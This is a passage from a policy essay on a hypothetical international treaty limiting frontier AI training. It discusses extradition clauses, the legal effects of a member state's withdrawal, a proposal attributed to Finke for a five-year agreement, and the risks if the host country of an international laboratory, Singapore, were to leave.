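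Extradition would work better between members. The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking obliges each member either to extradite a suspect found on its territory or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. If the AI treaty had such a clause, an engineer who flew from São Paulo to Paris could face trial in France whatever his nationality. The risk of trial and the loss of customers in every member state would deter most people who want an ordinary career, but would not stop a laboratory that the Brazilian government paid for and whose staff were content to stay in Brazil.

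### When a member leaves

The American ban would outlast a president's withdrawal from the treaty, but in other countries the result would depend on the statute's wording. If a statute defined the treaty as the version that binds the country, as Kiribati's act on chemical weapons does, the training limit could disappear from the law on the day of withdrawal. The statute should therefore contain its own limit, which would apply if the treaty stopped binding the country.

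Repeal could also free people already on trial. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that a defendant is entitled to the most lenient criminal law passed before the final judgment. If Germany left the treaty and legalised frontier training, a manager awaiting judgment for an earlier run would probably go free. A company in Germany that expected its government to leave would therefore have good reason to start training before the law changed. American federal law, by contrast, normally keeps old offences punishable after repeal.

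In his paper, Finke recommends that an agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out when members can safely raise the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. National laws would therefore need a way to raise the limit as well as lower it, whereas Article 5 of the example treaty only allows reductions. Finke also notes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare larger runs. They would have less reason to do so if every member's ban continued for a year after the treaty ended, as the American one could.

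When a member withdraws early and cites extraordinary events, the other members may not accept the reason. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognize its exit. A disputed exit from an AI treaty would matter less to companies in the remaining member states, because those states' own laws would still treat the departing state's new models as unauthorized.

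Withdrawal by the host country would be far more serious. If Singapore left, the international developer's laboratory, chips and weights would be in a non-member state, whose parliament could hand the laboratory to a local company or repeal the law exempting the developer's staff from the criminal ban. The agreement with the host should therefore stay in force for several years after withdrawal and require the host to let the developer move its staff and weights abroad. Even then, the other members could not be sure that Singapore had kept no copy of the weights.
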